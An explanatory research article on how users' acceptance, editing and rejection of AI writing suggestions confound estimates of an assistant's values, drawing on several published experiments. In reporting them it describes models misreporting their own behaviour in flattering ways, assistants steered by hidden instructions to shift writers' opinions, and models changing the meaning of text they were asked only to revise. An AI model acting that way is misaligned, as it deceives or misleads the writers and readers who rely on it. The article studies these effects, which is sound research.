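# How users' acceptance, editing and rejection of AI suggestions confound estimates of an assistant's values

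## From an assistant's suggestion to a user's finished text

An AI writing assistant is a program, usually a large language model inside an editor or chat window, that proposes wording to a person who is writing. Some assistants continue the sentence at the cursor, as autocomplete does in email. Others draft a passage on request or rework one that the user pastes in. The user decides what to keep, so the finished document mixes the model's wording with the user's own. Such documents are now common. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing is still among its leading uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of the writing requests it examined were to change the user's text, for instance by editing or translating it, and only a third were for new text.

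In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They count as a value any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a response, and they judge this from the responses alone, without claims about the model's inner nature. The *assistant's lean*, a similar but narrower notion, is the direction in which an assistant's suggestions tend on some question of value or opinion, over a stated set of writing situations. Huang and colleagues found that the values in Claude's responses varied with the task and often mirrored the user's own, so a figure for an assistant's lean means little unless we know which situations it covers.

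### Why look at what users write

Models' answers to questions about themselves are often weak guides to what they do, so giving a model a questionnaire about its values may not be a reliable shortcut. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten basic values for each of eight open models in two ways, from questionnaire answers and from the probability the model gave to value-laden replies to real people's queries. Two versions of the questionnaire agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none), but the average correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. Individual models ranged from 0.72 to slightly below zero on the longer questionnaire. A questionnaire may therefore describe a particular model quite well, but we can't tell whether it does from the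 answers alone.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a questionnaire about things that language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, instead of one that psychologists wrote for people. The answers still barely tracked human ratings of the models' behaviour (an average correlation of 0.09). Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations from a description of the situation. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour and tended to flatter the models. Blandfort and Pawar also cite several studies in which stated values did predict behaviour in particular settings, so asking models about their values may still be informative.

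None of these three studies tested a writing assistant. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey with the suggestions it offered to people writing short pieces. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values stated in the answers. Either the answers were a poor guide to the suggestions, or a piece about a favourite food gives little occasion to support or oppose those values.

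*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of political issues in that year's Swedish election, uses realistic requests for writing help instead of ideology tests. According to the paper, the resulting patterns may come from safety policies, system instructions or training decisions, and are not direct evidence of an underlying ideology. The term "lean" is consistent with that caution because it describes the suggestions without specifying their cause.

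A researcher who sends such requests sees what the assistant proposes, but most people outside the company that runs it see only the texts that users finish. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers routinely infer a writer's beliefs from a text, and the text they read is the finished one. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated from word frequencies alone that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs by the end of 2025. Their method can detect that a model contributed to a body of papers, but not what it proposed or what the writers rejected.

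### One sentence, from offer to print

Suppose Maria is writing to her local newspaper about a plan to close the high street to cars. She is mildly against it. She types "Closing the high street to cars would" and pauses, and grey words appear after the cursor: "make the town centre safer for families." She can press Tab to add them to her letter or keep typing to dismiss them. According to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), suggestions at the cursor are the most common way for AI wording to enter people's writing.

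Every suggestion that appears on Maria's screen is *offered text*, whether or not she uses it. If she presses Tab, it becomes *accepted text*, and her sentence supports the plan. If she then edits it so that the street becomes "safer for families and emptier for shopkeepers", most of the assistant's words remain, but the sentence now gives a reason for the plan and a reason against it. If she rejects the suggestion and types "finish off the few shops we have left", those words are *self-written text*, which is text she types without accepting a suggestion. The letter she sends is the *final text*, a mixture of accepted, edited and self-written passages. A newspaper reader would think she supported the plan in the first case, was undecided in the second and opposed it in the third, although the assistant offered the same words each time.

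Users tend to accept a *congruent suggestion*, one that agrees with the view they already held. This is an example of *selective uptake*, which means accepting suggestions at different rates depending on their content and the user. Selective uptake tends to keep the final text close to the user's own opinion. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong, instead moves the text towards the assistant's lean. For example, Maria, tired and near her deadline, might keep the line about families.

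Two measures describe how much of the assistant's wording Maria took. The *acceptance rate* is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. The *reliance share* is the proportion of the final text that came from the assistant. If Maria sees 20 suggestions and accepts 4, her acceptance rate is 0.2. If those 4 supply 360 of the letter's 900 characters, her reliance share is 0.4. The two measures can differ widely. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants in the baseline group accepted about 9% of the suggestions they saw, yet about 36% of their final text came from the model. The assistant fetched suggestions every half-second, so a writer could ignore most of them and still build much of an essay from the few accepted.

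Neither measure shows which side of an issue the accepted text favours, if any. Maria's four accepted suggestions might all be phrases like "I am writing to express my concern". Two-fifths of her letter would then come from the assistant, but none of that text would be about the high street.

The assistant can also influence text that the user writes herself. After rejecting the line about families, Maria may write her own sentence about children crossing the road, which had not occurred to her before. Counting accepted words would miss this *exposure effect*, a change in what the user writes or thinks caused by seeing a suggestion, whether or not she accepts it.

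Attributing words is even harder when an assistant handles whole passages. If Maria pastes in her own draft and asks for a better version, the new version is offered text, but many of its words are hers. Anyone computing a reliance share then has to decide whether to attribute a phrase the model left unchanged to Maria or to the assistant.

### Three quantities

Discussions of an assistant's influence often conflate the assistant's lean, the effect of access to it on the final text, and its effect on what the user thinks, though each needs its own evidence.

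The lean is a property of the text the assistant offers, so it can be measured without users accepting any suggestions. A researcher could take the opening lines of 500 letters about the high street, collect what the assistant proposes after each, score every suggestion as for or against the closure, and average the scores.

The assistant's effect on the final text is the difference between what people write with it and what the same people would have written without it. For Maria, *Y*₁ is the stance of the letter she would finish with the assistant, and *Y*₀ is the stance of the letter she would finish alone. She writes only one of the two, so researchers can't observe the difference for her. But they can estimate the average difference across many people, E[*Y*₁] − E[*Y*₀], by randomly assigning who writes with the assistant. The people assigned to write without it form the *control group*,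 and the gap between the two groups' average stances estimates what Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, call the average total effect. An *intention-to-treat comparison* compares everyone given the assistant with everyone not given it, however much they used it, so a participant who never presses Tab still counts in the assistant group.

The effect on the user's opinion is E[*V*₁] − E[*V*₀], where *V*, the user's opinion after writing, replaces *Y*. Measuring it requires a survey as well as the text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) scored the opinions in participants' posts and asked for their opinions afterwards. The assistant shifted both relative to a control group.

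The assistant's effect on the letters can differ from its effect on the writers' opinions, and neither has to match its lean. If most writers firmly oppose the closure, they might reject nearly every suggestion in favour of it, and even a strong lean towards the closure would have little effect on the letters. An assistant with no lean, which offers as many arguments for the closure as against it, could still make each side's letters more one-sided, because supporters would accept the arguments for it and opponents the arguments against. If the two sides were equal in number, the average position of the letters would stay the same, and an average effect of zero would hide the change. Maria may accept a sentence because it is late, which changes her letter but not her opinion. She may also reject a sentence and find the next morning that it has partly persuaded her.

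The user's filtering therefore needs different treatment in each calculation. When an analyst estimates the assistant's lean from published letters, the writers' choices about which suggestions to keep introduce an error. The analyst can calculate its size given the rates at which different users accept different suggestions. An estimate of the assistant's effect on the letters page should include the filtering, because the newspaper's readers never see the suggestions that Maria rejected. Correcting for her rejections would produce a figure for letters that nobody sent. Filtering is also part of how the assistant affects opinions, but it is a less reliable guide to that effect, since a rejected suggestion can still influence the person who read it.

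### In what sense users' choices confound

In the loose sense, an estimate is confounded when it mixes what one wanted to measure with something else. Any estimate of the assistant's lean that comes from final text is confounded in this sense, because the text also reflects what the user accepted, edited and rejected, as well as the user's skill and habits.

Statisticians define a confounder more strictly, always in relation to a particular treatment (whatever the analyst is considering as the cause) and a particular outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) start from the traditional idea of a variable that precedes the treatment, is associated with it, and is associated with the outcome among people who had the same treatment. This idea is too broad, because adjusting for some variables that fit it creates bias where there was none. Their narrower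 definition relies on sufficient sets. A set of pre-treatment variables is sufficient if, among people who are alike on all of them, who gets the treatment is unrelated to the outcome each person would have with or without it. A pre-treatment variable *C* is then a confounder if there is some set of other pre-treatment variables *X* such that *X* and *C* together are sufficient, but no smaller part of that combined set is.

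Acceptance does not meet this definition. Suppose the treatment is writing with the assistant and the outcome is the letter's stance. Maria can accept a suggestion only after the assistant offers it, so her acceptance comes after the treatment. Acceptance is a mediator, a variable on the path from the treatment to the outcome, and here it filters the assistant's wording before it reaches the letter. It is also a *post-treatment variable*, meaning one measured after the assistant was introduced that the assistant may have changed.

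Maria's prior view differs in that she held it before the first suggestion appeared, and it affects both what she accepts and what she writes herself. Suppose the treatment is accepting suggestions that favour the closure, and the outcome is still the letter's stance. Supporters of the plan accept more of those suggestions, but they would have written more favourable letters anyway. If we compared people who accepted many with people who accepted few, we would attribute to the assistant opinions that the writers already held. If nothing else affects both acceptance and stance, adjusting for the prior view alone is sufficient, and the prior view is a confounder in the strict sense. If writing skill also affects both, then skill belongs in *X* and the prior view is still a confounder.

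Random assignment solves only part of this problem. When a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, supporters and opponents are split about evenly between the groups, so prior views do not confound the effect of having it. But users still choose whether to press Tab to accept a suggestion, and their prior views can influence that choice. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a perfect randomised trial identifies a treatment's total effect but may not identify effects that run through a mediator, because it does not randomise the mediator. Outside experiments, people also choose whether to use an assistant, and those with firm opinions about the high street might prefer to write alone, so prior views can confound the effect of having it too.

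If Maria stated her opinion of the plan before she began the letter, an analyst can compare her with other writers who held the same opinion. The analyst can't use her acceptances in the same way, because they depend partly on what the assistant showed her. Even with a perfect record of her opinions, the analyst would still need the suggestions she saw, including the ones she ignored, to measure the assistant's lean.

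## How the user's own words change what the assistant offers

Even a complete list of the suggestions Maria saw would not cleanly measure the assistant's lean, because her own words helped produce them. An autocomplete model generates a likely continuation of the text before the cursor. "Closing the high street to cars would" could lead to praise or criticism, but most natural continuations of "The council's reckless plan to close the high street would" are critical, so the model will probably offer one of those. A supporter who wrote a more favorable opening would get a different suggestion from the same model. The user's views therefore affect what the model offers before she accepts or rejects anything.

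Designers usually want an assistant's suggestions to follow the user's own words. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), one assistant's prompt instructs the model to "seamlessly continue from where the user left off" with a single sentence of fewer than 20 words. A personalised version adds a summary of the user's writing style. Few people would want to write with an assistant that ignored their argument, though it would be easier to study.

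### The loop between writer and assistant

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process formally. At step *t*, the document is in a state *s*ₜ, which is the text so far. The assistant draws a suggestion *a*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on this state, written *a*ₜ ~ π(*a* | *s*ₜ). The user then gives a response *u*ₜ, such as accepting, editing or rejecting the suggestion, and the document moves to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = T(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *u*ₜ). Only the user can change the document, but because the next suggestion depends on the new state, every change she makes alters what the assistant is likely to offer next.

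An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a measurement. Suppose the assistant's suggestions favour the closure 60% of the time after a neutral opening, 80% after a sentence in favour of it and 30% after a sentence against it. A hundred undecided writers start with the same neutral words, and each accepts the first suggestion. Sixty now have a sentence for the closure and forty have one against. Across all hundred, the next suggestion still favours the closure 60% of the time (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%), but the rate is now 80% for sixty of the writers and 30% for the other forty. The two groups differ only in which first suggestion they happened to get.

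Writers with firm opinions choose for themselves which side their first sentence takes. Suppose they all type that sentence, and three-quarters of them oppose the closure. If 80% of the next suggestions favour the closure after a supportive sentence and 30% do after an opposing one, then 42.5% favour it overall (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30%). An analyst with a complete log of offered text would conclude that the assistant leans slightly against the plan. In a town where three-quarters of the writers support the closure, 67.5% of the same assistant's suggestions would favour it.

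The lean in a log of suggestions is Σ *p*(*c*)*L*(*c*), where *L*(*c*) is the average stance of the suggestions in context *c* and *p*(*c*) is the share of suggestions made in that context. *L* describes the assistant, while users largely determine *p* through what they write and accept. Two groups of users can therefore produce different results for the same assistant.

Fang and colleagues distinguish assistants that use only the local text from "stateful" ones that also use the history of the interaction. They compared the two at 1,688 points in 60 human-written articles, with a language model standing in for the writer and applying a series of tests to decide whether to accept each suggestion. With history, the simulated acceptance rate for the model DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 7.0% to 10.4%. The experiment did not measure opinions, but it suggests that a rise in acceptance can be hard to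 interpret. If Maria accepts more suggestions in her tenth letter than in her first, she may have moved towards the assistant, or it may have used their history to fit its suggestions to her.

### A hidden instruction against the writer's opinion

Jakesch and colleagues encountered this adaptation while building their experiment on GPT-3, a model long since superseded. They wanted one assistant to argue that social media is good for society and another to argue the opposite. They first inserted a hidden instruction before the participant's text to explain one side. In early trials this worked until a writer argued strongly for the other side, when the model's continuations switched to the writer's side. Training the model further on opinionated text also failed to produce the intended opinion consistently.

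To solve this, they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the last sentence the participant had written, telling the model to write one sentence that continued the essay and explained why social media is good (or bad). Because the instruction moved forward as the participant wrote, the assigned side always appeared near the end of the model's input, however much contrary text came earlier.

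To check the result, Jakesch and colleagues had raters label a sample of the suggestions that participants saw. When the model suggested a full sentence, 86% of suggestions supported the intended view, 8% argued that social media is both good and bad, and 6% opposed the intended view or took no side. When the model completed a sentence that the participant had begun, those shares were 62%, 19% and 19%.

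A few words from the user were associated with a drop of 24 percentage points, even though the assistant was built to resist the user's influence. Participants decided where to pause and the assistant responded to the pause, so the comparison is not an experiment. People who stopped halfway through a sentence may have been making more difficult or more qualified points. The second half of a sentence can also be hard to label. Still, after an opening such as "Although it helps people keep in touch," a model that writes grammatical English has little room for simple praise.

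To a writer, an assistant that adapts to their text can seem to agree with them. One participant whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed had started to type about how social media helps people with shared interests when the assistant offered text "along the lines of what I was thinking". That suggestion may have come from the hidden instruction or from the participant's own opening words, and an analyst can't tell which from a record of the suggestion alone. Counting suggestions that match users' views therefore overstates how closely the assistant's own lean matches theirs, unless the analyst also knows what the users had already written.

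### How much the user supplies

When an assistant drafts or rewrites whole passages, the user may supply anything from a bare opinion to a finished text. Röttger and colleagues compared these kinds of input. In their main experiment, each writer rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points, and wrote a full paragraph. The researchers then gave one of these three inputs, chosen at random, to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, which wrote its own paragraph. Readers rated both the writer's paragraph and the assisted one without knowing which was which.

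Distortion here is the absolute gap between the ratings of assisted and unassisted paragraphs. Averaged across 20 scales that ran from 0 to 100, it was 10.5 points when the model received only the numerical rating and 10.2 with bullet points. With the full paragraph, it fell to 6.0 when the model was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it.

The distortion was only slightly smaller when the model had the bullet points than when it had the rating, which is surprising because only the bullet points gave the writer's reasons for the opinion. Having the writer's own sentences cut the distortion roughly in half, perhaps because readers infer much about a writer from tone and phrasing, which a list of reasons leaves out.

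These figures average quite different qualities, including how clear, informative and confident the writing seemed, so the 4.8 points do not measure a shift in political position. They also include the writers' edits and exclude cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so they describe text that people might plausibly have used, which differs slightly from the text the assistant offered. Bullet points distorted how extreme the writer's position appeared more than any other input did.

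A difference in the type of input can therefore be mistaken for a difference between assistants. Suppose readers of one newspaper give a model notes to turn into letters, while readers of another give it finished letters to polish. The first group's letters would probably be more distorted, and someone who compared the two sets might attribute this to the model, even if both groups used the same one.

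### Holding the context fixed

The researcher can solve this problem by choosing the contexts instead of leaving them to users, as with the 500 opening lines about the high street. In the notation above, this means setting *p*(*c*) and measuring *L*(*c*).

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, varied how users framed political issues in requests to write a text from scratch. They took 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with language models and combined them with 212 political issues. They framed each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, for instance as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". They tested eight models on a subset of 1,000 templates and had another model classify the stance of each response.

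With neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its responses on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those the stance was positive or negative, and on the other 69 it was neutral or ambivalent. When the request specified a side, the model mostly complied. It was consistently positive on 167 issues with positive framing and consistently negative on 197 with negative framing, though it hedged by mentioning the other side on 77 and 86 of these, respectively.

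A user's framing can therefore override the default stance on most issues, but the default still has some effect. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote only positively about an issue under neutral framing, the less often it wrote only negatively when asked to, with a correlation of −0.65 across issues. Both neutral and one-sided requests were needed, because one-sided requests mostly measure how readily the model follows its user, which neutral requests don't show. Reporting results for each framing separately is more informative than averaging the three, because the right weights depend on who is using the assistant and for what.

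Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, specified the writer's position on a finer scale. They gave a model one of 112 debate propositions and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument. In a separate call, the same model read the argument and chose which of the five positions it expressed. Perfect preservation would score 1 and random guessing 0.2. None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts.

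GPT-5.4 failed far more often on moderate positions than on strong ones. It preserved "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time and "disagree strongly" 98.2%, but "agree" only 14.7% and "disagree" 13.6%, and it turned most of the moderate positions into strong ones. Maria is mildly against the closure, and if she asked for a letter that says so, she might well get one that reads as firmly against it. Assistance also made positions look more extreme in the bullet-point result for the newspaper-style paragraphs that Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

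However, some of the drift in Liu and colleagues' experiment comes from the reading step. A model may write a suitably mild argument and then misread it as a strong one. A comparison with human readers on a single proposition suggested that both steps contribute. The percentages therefore include drift from both the model's writing and its reading, and they probably overstate the drift from writing alone.

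An average over a balanced set of requests would hide this kind of drift, because hardened support and hardened opposition cancel out.

### The same drafts, revised by authors and by models

Besides making requests and stating positions, users give assistants text they have already written, and work on such text is the most common kind of writing help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a fixed-context study of revision and a separate experiment with live users. The revision study used 86 essays arguing for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from a human expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, so each model's revision can be compared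 with the student's own.

In one of several comparisons, the researchers measured how much each essay changed overall by converting it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The writers' own revisions moved their essays short distances in varied directions. When told simply to revise the essay, all three models moved the essays further and in much the same direction, with the largest shifts from gpt-5-mini and the smallest from claude-haiku.

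The gap was similar for word frequencies. On a measure where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often, most of the authors' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3 when compared with their first drafts. Revisions by claude-haiku averaged 0.48, and many by gpt-5-mini exceeded 0.7. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the authors typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models used 37–54% more words with positive associations and 24–38% more with negative associations.

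Some revisions changed the argument itself. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a revision for grammar, claude-haiku reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models pushed the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for large changes in wording, because it comes from reading examples, without a count of how many essays changed sides. The essays' embeddings moved in a common direction, but embeddings also respond to style, and replacing "I" with formal prose in 86 essays could move them all the same way. Scoring the stance of each draft and both of its revisions would measure the shift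 directly.

The results for light editing also need careful interpretation. The paper's "minimal" edits came from a prompt to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which barely limits how much a model can change. The grammar prompt was narrower, and the changes were much smaller. Without the expert's comments, grammar revisions by gemini-2.5-flash shifted the essays by 0.012 in one embedding, and those by gpt-5-mini by 0.013. With the comments, the shifts were about three times as large, at 0.033 and 0.042. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix only the grammar. Much of the change in the "grammar-only" condition may therefore reflect the expert's advice. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks only for grammar corrections would probably see less change.

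Using fixed drafts removes the differences between users that distort a log of suggestions, but it also removes the back-and-forth between user and model. Each model revised each essay once, whereas a real user might object to the result, ask for another version and get something closer to the original. The design also can't show what users would have kept, because none of the 86 essay writers saw the revisions. The student who was sceptical of self-driving cars might have accepted claude-haiku's corrections and restored the original conclusion, or might have submitted the whole revision without noticing that the conclusion had changed.

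## Why users accept some suggestions and reject others

Suppose the assistant offers Maria ten sentences in favour of closing the high street and ten against. If she accepts the ones she agrees with, she might take two in favour and six against, and three-quarters of her accepted text would oppose the plan. If she is in a hurry and accepts half of everything, she takes five of each, and her accepted text has the same balance as the offered text. Whether her accepted text resembles her own opinion or the assistant's lean therefore depends on why she accepts suggestions, but an analyst could learn almost nothing about that from her acceptance rate, which would be 0.4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

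### The social media experiment

Much of the evidence on uptake comes from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. They recruited 1,506 people in the United States and asked each to reply, in at least five sentences, to an online post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 508 people to receive AI suggestions arguing that it is, 491 to receive suggestions arguing that it isn't, and 507 to a control group that wrote without an assistant. A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after a writer paused. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

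A separate group of 500 people then judged the sentences in the finished posts. A sentence scored 1 if it described social media as good for society, −1 if it described it as bad, and 0 if it did both or neither. The control group was slightly critical, with 38% of sentences negative and 28% positive. Each assistant shifted the average score towards its own side by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

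The writers' opinions also shifted, though by less. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation for each assistant.

Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Another 25% were shared, usually because the writer began a sentence and accepted the rest, and 11.5% came entirely from the assistant. Use of the assistant varied widely. About a quarter of users accepted nothing (though the suggestions may still have affected them), while one in ten took more than 75% of their post from the assistant. Pooling the accepted text from this experiment would therefore overrepresent a small group of heavy users.

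### Agreement

In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, participants whose own views matched the assistant's accepted more suggestions than those who disagreed with it. This is what we would expect if people accept suggestions they agree with, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the shift in the posts. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating an opinion may make people feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, and the assistant had already shifted those answers by 14% of a standard deviation.

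Even a small shift in recalled views could matter a lot if the people who accepted the most suggestions were also the ones whose memories changed. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 opponents of social media use an assistant that favours it, and ten people on each side accept most of its suggestions, so prior views make no difference to acceptance. Now suppose five of the ten opponents who accepted a lot later remember having been supporters. The analyst would count 55 supporters, of whom 15 (27%) accepted a lot, and 45 opponents, of whom 5 (11%) did. Agreement would seem to more than double heavy acceptance, although the recalled views had moved by only 10% of a standard deviation. This is an extreme case because all the misremembering happens among heavy users, but it shows why it matters whether the analyst asks about prior views before or after people use the assistant.

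*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in a later experiment. That experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). The assistant therefore couldn't have influenced those answers.

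Interviews also suggest that agreement matters. Bhat and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then played back each session and asked about their decisions. Most said they accepted suggestions mainly because they broadly agreed with them. But the standard was often low, and some people accepted anything that didn't contradict what they were going to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

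That participant agreed with each sentence and still ended up with a post that leaned the other way. This can happen when someone accepts each point an assistant makes but disagrees with the view the points add up to. For example, Maria may believe that closing the high street would make it safer but think the damage to the shops matters more. If the assistant only ever mentions safety, she can honestly agree with each suggestion and finish with a letter in favour of the plan. People with mixed views therefore probably reject fewer suggestions that favour the other side than people who see nothing good in it.

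Rejections are also hard to interpret. Some of the interviewees rejected suggestions because they disagreed, but others did so because the wording didn't sound like them, the suggestion described an experience they had never had, or they found it unoriginal. One rejected a suggestion they called "fine" because they preferred to make the point in their own way. An analyst who counts every rejection as disagreement would overestimate how much users' opinions differ from the assistant's.

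Gao and colleagues compared the broader values of 149 participants from India and the United States with those of GPT-4o, using the same 15 questions for both. Participants whose answers were further from the model's tended to have a lower acceptance rate and reliance share, mainly because of differences on social values.

This analysis was exploratory and included only participants who had seen a chart of the model's answers. Participants may also have had little to disagree with, since the suggestions were mostly neutral and fewer than 1% contradicted any given value. They may have used the assistant less because the chart made it seem unlike them, regardless of what it suggested. In that case, the difference in values would reduce how much text they accepted without necessarily changing the views expressed in that text.

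### Fluent prose and saved effort

Several of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees accepted suggestions because they were well written. One praised the assistant's writing as superior "whether it's negative or positive". Another began to believe the suggestions because the vocabulary sounded to them like that of someone who had researched the subject. This respect for the assistant didn't depend much on agreeing with it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 15% of participants whose views the assistant contradicted said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

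In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of research papers, and offered a bonus if reviewers accepted the results. Some abstracts were the originals, and GPT-4o had written others from extracts of the same papers. When participants didn't know the source, they made fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts and rated them as more readable. Readability is a plausible reason for the lighter editing, but the experiment can't isolate its effect because the two sets of abstracts may also have differed in other ways. When participants knew the source, they edited both kinds by similar amounts.

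If an assistant writes equally well on both sides of a question, users who accept well-written suggestions will accept both sides, and the text they accept will resemble the text they were offered. But if its sentences for the closure are crisp and its sentences against are full of qualifications, the same users will favour the closure without intending to. The text they accept would then exaggerate any lean the assistant already had in that direction.

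Convenience is hard to measure because suggestions can reduce effort without saving much time. One interviewee said that it took less effort to read a sentence and decide whether they agreed than to think of one, and another treated suggestions as "more like a default". Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment, in which people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They had suggestions on screen for an average of almost two minutes out of roughly four. Reading the suggestions seems to have used up much of the time they saved on composing.

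In the same experiment, the assistant's effect was larger among people who wrote quickly. It moved posts by 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience explains some but not all of the effect. However, accepting text makes people faster, so writing time is a post-treatment variable. Someone who reads three long suggestions carefully, agrees with them and accepts them will also finish early, so the fast group may contain many people who accepted a lot for reasons other than haste.

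To the extent that people accept suggestions to save effort, they take the first acceptable sentence instead of the one that best expresses their view. The text they accept then depends heavily on what the assistant offers first.

### Trust, and who ends up using the assistant

Trust can change a user's standards partway through a document. Two of the interviewees said they read the first few suggestions in full, found them good, and then began pressing Tab before reading to the end. One placed the change at about the fourth sentence.

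When early suggestions fit what users have just written, users can come to trust the assistant and accept later suggestions without checking them. In a long document, the accepted text might therefore reflect the user's views more closely near the beginning and the assistant's lean more near the end. In the short posts that Jakesch and colleagues studied, the assistants influenced the first sentences about as much as the last, so growing trust was probably not a major cause of the overall shift. Longer documents and repeated use would be a better test.

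Three other interviewees found the assistant mainly intrusive. One noticed how positive its suggestions were and decided not to use them. When people like this stop accepting suggestions, a larger share of the accepted text comes from people the assistant suits, and a researcher who reads only that text would overestimate how happy users are with the assistant's views.

What people learn about an assistant beforehand may also affect how much they use it. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, people who saw the chart of GPT-4o's values just before writing had an average reliance share of 0.24, compared with 0.36 for people who saw no chart. Two other groups answered the values questions themselves before seeing the chart, and people in one of these groups saw their own answers beside the model's. The two groups' shares were 0.30 and 0.32, too close to 0.36 to rule out chance. A test of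 all four groups together found no clear difference either (*p* = 0.13), so the evidence that the chart reduced reliance is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, showing people a chart can cut the assistant's share of the text by a third while the model and its instructions stay the same.

The difference between countries was larger. Across all four groups, the average reliance share was 0.44 for Indian participants and 0.18 for Americans. The experiment doesn't establish why, and the gap could reflect differences in attitudes to AI, experience of writing in English, or something else. The sample had almost equal numbers of Indians and Americans, so if their essays were equally long, about 70% of the accepted text would be in Indian participants' essays. A tally of accepted text would therefore mostly describe how the assistant completes Indian writers' essays on subjects such as their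 favourite festival.

### Separating automation bias from agreement

If Maria accepts the line about families, she may have agreed with it or barely read it. The social media experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because neither answer to its question is simply wrong. To tell them apart, researchers need suggestions whose quality they know in advance. If people accept a clearly faulty suggestion as readily as a sound one, they probably aren't checking enough or don't know enough to recognise the fault.

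Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran an experiment with students on a data science course at an American university. Each student drafted a short proposal for a study, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggested revisions. The researchers had instructed the model to make four of them sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit the kind of document. Sixty-five students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

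| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Students who only had to choose accepted flawed suggestions almost as often as sound ones. Having to give a reason reduced the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion (the number of acceptances per rejection) by about 73%, and there was no sign that it reduced acceptance of sound ones. The 73% comes from a statistical model that accounts for some students being more willing than others to accept any suggestion. The percentages in the table alone imply a reduction in those odds of about 63%.

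Students were randomly assigned to give reasons or not, so the two groups should have had similar opinions and knowledge. The drop therefore suggests that many students who didn't have to give reasons could have caught more of the flaws but didn't look closely enough. In that group, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, and these students spent a median of 53 seconds on their decisions, compared with about two minutes for the rest. However, Tao and colleagues can't tell whether giving reasons helped in itself or just slowed students down. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. The acceptance rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because half of the suggestions were deliberately bad.

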